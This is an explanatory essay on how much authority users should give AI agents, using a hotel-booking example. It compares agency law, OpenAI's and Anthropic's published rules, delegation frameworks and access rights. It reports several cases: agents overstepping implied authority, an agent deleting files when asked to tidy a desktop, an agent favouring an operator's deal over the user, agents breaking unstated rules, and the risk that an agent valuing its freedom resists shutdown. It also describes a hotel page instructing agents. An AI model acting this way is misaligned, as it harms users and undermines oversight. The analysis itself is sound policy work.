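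Finally, the agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal any facts it knows or should know that she would want or that are material to its duties. The booking agent should mention that the cheaper rate is non-refundable, that the last tram leaves before the conference dinner ends, and that one hotel pays it a commission. This duty is valuable because it applies even if she doesn't ask. But as Kolt observes, it is unclear what an AI agent "knows". It may have opened a page containing the cancellation terms without taking them into account.

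### How computer scientists treat the same gaps

*AI Agents and the Law* compares these rules with the methods of computer science. Both disciplines accept that nobody can list everything an agent should and shouldn't do. The law relies on reasonableness, backed by the threat of liability. Computer scientists describe the problem as an incomplete objective. They train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, hoping these values will guide the models when their instructions don't cover a situation.

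That training makes an agent less likely to do something outrageous to complete an innocent task, but it doesn't settle what the user has implicitly authorized, which changes with the circumstances. For example, one shopping agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. An instruction to get the best price would seem to rule out that purchase, but the user might prefer expensive eggs to none if bird flu has emptied the shops.

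The comparison also shows that the computer-science approach omits loyalty and disclosure to third parties. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it for $425 and for $450 but buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The agent has obeyed the instruction and done nothing that safety training would normally treat as harmful, and the user may never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Disclosure matters because third parties may want to know whom the agent represents before they do business with it.

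In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against simply applying the law for human agents to software. They use that law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to avoid them. One is the application programming interface (API), through which a program sends requests to another company's computers. An API can refuse a forbidden request, whereas a court can usually only punish someone afterwards. They also recommend that developers include loyalty among the values they train into models, and that agents explain themselves both before they act and after mistakes.

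An interface enforces express limits well. A payment service can reject any charge above €600, however persuasive the agent's reasons. An interface is much less useful for implied limits, because a hotel's booking system will accept a non-refundable payment even if the user would have strongly objected to it.

### Why the usual remedies work badly

The law's default rules rely on some way of making agents follow them. Kolt examines incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and finds problems with using each on AI agents.

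Employers give people incentives by linking their pay to results. An AI agent has no use for money unless someone designs it to want money, which fits the experiments in which promises of payment had no detectable effect on how well models worked. An agent that cared about its own finances would also have a new reason to cheat its user. Kolt adds that many AI failures come from a lack of competence, which incentives can't fix.

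Human experts are already hard to monitor because the people who hire them often lack their knowledge. AI agents also work in large numbers and faster than anyone can follow. Kolt quotes three other legal scholars who call it circular to ask people to check systems that are meant to outperform them. Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but they can fail in the same ways, and their presence may lead people to trust the agents too much. Even when a monitor identifies a problem, someone or something still has to stop it.

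Enforcement depends on being able to take something away from the agent. A principal can dismiss or sue a human agent, or damage their reputation. Prison and embarrassment don't deter software, and shutting it down may be expensive if a business depends on it. Designing agents to value their own freedom would make the threat of shutdown meaningful, but would also give them a reason to resist being shut down.

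These objections are strongest against attempts to discipline the agent itself. The company that runs it does have money and a reputation, and Kolt would base regulation partly on liability. His other two principles are visibility, which makes agents' activities easier to follow, and inclusivity, which widens alignment beyond the wishes of a single user. Liability could make a company more careful about commissions and payment limits, but it would be harder to use for mistakes about taste, because a user would struggle to prove that booking a decent hotel by a tram stop was unreasonable.

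### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write default rules, including OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Both documents distinguish the user from the business that builds a product on the model, such as a travel company that offers a booking agent. OpenAI calls this business the developer, and Anthropic calls it the operator.

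| Issue | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask where appropriate | On long tasks, look for ways to ask without stopping work |
| Agreed scope | Act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on actions, subgoals and costs | Stay within what one has been asked and authorised to do |
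| Irreversible actions | Minimise and disclose them, and prefer reversible alternatives | Take special care before destructive actions, when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile |
| Conflict between operator and user | The developer's instructions rank above the user's, but below OpenAI's own rules | Usually follow the operator, who may restrict the agent's help but not turn the agent against the user |

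According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its rules on scope and side effects date from September 2025, and the August 2026 update lists no change to them. The rules compare the agent to a consultant who has agreed a scope of work with a client. As an example of what can go wrong, OpenAI (2025) describes an agent that deletes the files when asked to "clean up my desktop".

The two companies largely agree about what a careful agent would do, and neither gives a number for how sure the agent should be before acting. Anthropic puts more weight on the downsides of waiting. Its advice to ask and carry on with other work resembles the best plan in the models of searching and asking, where the agent can do something else until it gets an answer.

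OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how they expect an agent to reach its decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which every rule and instruction has a level of authority. A few hard rules bind everyone. Most others are defaults that developers or users can change, though only an explicit instruction can override some of these, such as truthfulness. OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. Anthropic also has a few absolute prohibitions, but otherwise prefers to cultivate good values and judgment in the model, which it hopes will carry over better than rules to situations nobody anticipated.

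OpenAI and Anthropic differ in emphasis. For side effects, OpenAI gives the model considerations to balance rather than a mechanical rule, such as avoiding bad surprises and keeping actions in proportion to the goal. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and easier to check.

Conflicts between operator and user matter most when the operator earns a commission. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents both allow a travel company to build an agent that books only its partners' hotels. Anthropic rules out deceiving users in ways that damage their interests, whatever the operator wants. OpenAI promises never to use its own standing instructions to compromise a model's objectivity on purpose, but only in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Agency law would require a human travel agent to tell the client about the commission and get her consent to it, which neither document clearly requires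 of an AI.

OpenAI's phrase "explicit or implicit agreement" closely matches express and implied authority, and has the same weakness, which is that an agent can infer more permission than anyone meant to give. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions this way. Since October 2025 the Model Spec has also allowed models to treat tool output as having implicit authority in some cases, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. An employer's travel policy in the user's email might qualify, but a line on a hotel's website telling agents to choose the prepaid rate should not.

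Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, and a model can behave well in training for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

### Matching authority to the task

General instructions to be careful don't specify how much freedom an agent should have on a particular task. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, bases that freedom on the task's characteristics. Three are especially relevant here: criticality (how important the task is and how much harm a failure would do), reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects), and verifiability (how easily and cheaply someone can check the result).

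For routine work that is reversible and not critical, the proposal would give agents standing permissions so that they don't have to keep asking the user. For high-stakes work, an agent would receive permission only when needed and only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If a step fails, the system can automatically try another agent when the step is reversible, but must stop or call a person when it is critical and irreversible.

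Applied to the hotel, the proposal suggests roughly the following:

| Step | Can the user undo it? | How can she check it? | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices and tram times | Nothing to undo | Look at the sources | Standing permission |
| Book a refundable room | Yes, until the deadline | Read the confirmation | Standing permission up to a price limit |
| Pay €510 with no refund | No | Read the terms before payment | Permission for this payment only, after she approves it |
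| Judge which hotel she would like | Only if the booking is refundable | Only by her own opinion | Ask her, or offer her both |

Permissions can be narrower than access to a whole account. The agent might be able to read her calendar for the conference week but not change it, or search her email for the travel policy but not send messages. If it hires a specialist agent to find rooms, it should pass on only the permissions that job needs. Agency law is stricter about delegation. According to Kolt, a human agent can usually appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her and must protect her interests.

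The proposal requires a precise way to check the result before anyone delegates a task. If a result would be too subjective, complicated or expensive to check, the system should keep dividing the task until each part can be checked. This works well for software, where a test can show whether each part runs. "Find me a good hotel" is harder to divide. An agent could turn it into "within ten minutes' walk, under €180 and rated at least 8 for quiet", and a program could check all three conditions. But the agent would have made the result checkable by guessing the user's preferences, which the request left out. Under the proposal, highly subjective tasks usually still need a person to specify what is valuable and give feedback along the way.

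The proposal also recommends placing fewer restrictions on agents with good reputations, but warns that an agent could build such a reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Criticality and reversibility are safer grounds for setting limits because they depend on the task, not on how trustworthy the agent seems. However, the proposal gives no formula for weighing them against the harm from delay, so someone still has to decide, for example, how long an agent should wait for approval to book the last available room.

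### Who may let an agent into an account

So far the user has been free to give the agent whatever access she likes, but a travel site she books through may refuse to let software operate her account. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether the site, the user, or a certification scheme should control such access.

Under one definition, a delegation right is an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy act in her name, using only privileges she already has. She can revoke the delegation at any time. The right therefore sets only an outer limit on what an agent may do. For example, if her account lets her pay €510 in advance, the agent still needs her authority to do so.

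The model has three parties: the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform, such as a travel site. Each invests before they bargain over the gains. The user sets up her preferences and ways of monitoring the agent, the provider adapts the agent to the site, and the site improves its security and fraud detection. Because contracts are incomplete, the party that controls access can demand a larger share once the others have invested, which economists call a hold-up.

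Zhang and Xu use Shapley values to divide the gains according to each party's contribution. A simplified example, with figures that are not theirs, shows how control affects investment. Suppose automated booking is worth €90 more in total than booking by hand.

| | Site can refuse the agent | User has a right to use it |
|---|---|---|
| User's share | €30 | €45 |
| Provider's share | €30 | €45 |
| Site's share | €30 | €0 |
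| Provider's return on €20 of work that adds €45 to the total | €15 | €22.50 |

If the site can refuse, the gains require all three parties, so each gets a third. If the user has a protected right, she and the provider don't need the site's consent, so they split the gains equally. The provider will therefore do the extra work only when the user has this right, even though the work would add €25 to the total after costs in both cases.

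The user's right creates a different problem. A badly made agent might overload the site, expose other people's data or make fraud harder to detect. The agent's provider bears only part of this harm, so it spends too little on preventing it. Zhang and Xu propose protecting access only for agents that meet a verifiable standard. The standard would cover the user's explicit authorisation, revocability, records of what the agent did, limits on how fast it sends requests, and careful handling of data. A site could not turn away a certified agent just for being automated, but could still exclude uncertified ones.

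In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification wastes less of the potential gain than either of the simpler arrangements. The simulations use assumed values for illustration and don't estimate effects on any real platform. Zhang and Xu don't claim that one arrangement is always best. Platform control looks better where privacy or security matters most, as on a social network that holds information about a user's friends. If most of the value comes from what the user and the provider contribute, the user's right to delegate looks better.

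### When a fixed rule is better than judgment

A rule such as "never make a non-refundable payment without asking", unlike "use good judgment about payments", lets the user know in advance what the agent will do and lets a program check the agent's records for violations. OpenAI also argues for explicit rules on the grounds that a model seldom knows the user's full situation. It argues that more intelligent models will still need such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. The *AM-Bench* results also support writing limits down, since agents often broke unstated rules.

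Fixed rules are most useful when a mistake would cost far more than a question. If the user could lose €510 and a question costs her €5, the agent should act without asking only if it is more than 99% sure. Suppose it believes it is 99.5% sure but is right only 98% of the time. Acting then costs her €10.20 on average, about twice the cost of asking. If its estimate is accurate, acting costs €2.55 on average, so a rule that it must always ask wastes €2.45. The rule therefore costs her little and protects her from a small error in the agent's confidence that she would find very hard to detect.

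The same rule would be a nuisance for refundable rooms, where she can easily correct a mistake. It would help her only if the agent's estimate were badly wrong.

Rules can also go wrong in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose the user is on a plane, a trade fair has filled the town, and the last room within reach is non-refundable. An agent that follows the rule will leave her with nowhere to sleep. She could add an exception for emergencies, like the one that lets human agents appoint helpers without permission, but the agent would then have to judge what counts as an emergency. Booking sites constantly warn that only one room is left, so an agent that treated every such warning as an emergency would seldom ask her first.

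A more reliable improvement is to specify what the agent should do if she doesn't answer. For example, it could wait an hour and then book the nearest refundable room, even if that means a long tram ride. She can cancel the booking when she lands, and nobody has to decide whether the situation is an emergency. If no refundable room is left, the agent also needs to be told whether she would rather risk €510 or arrive without a room.
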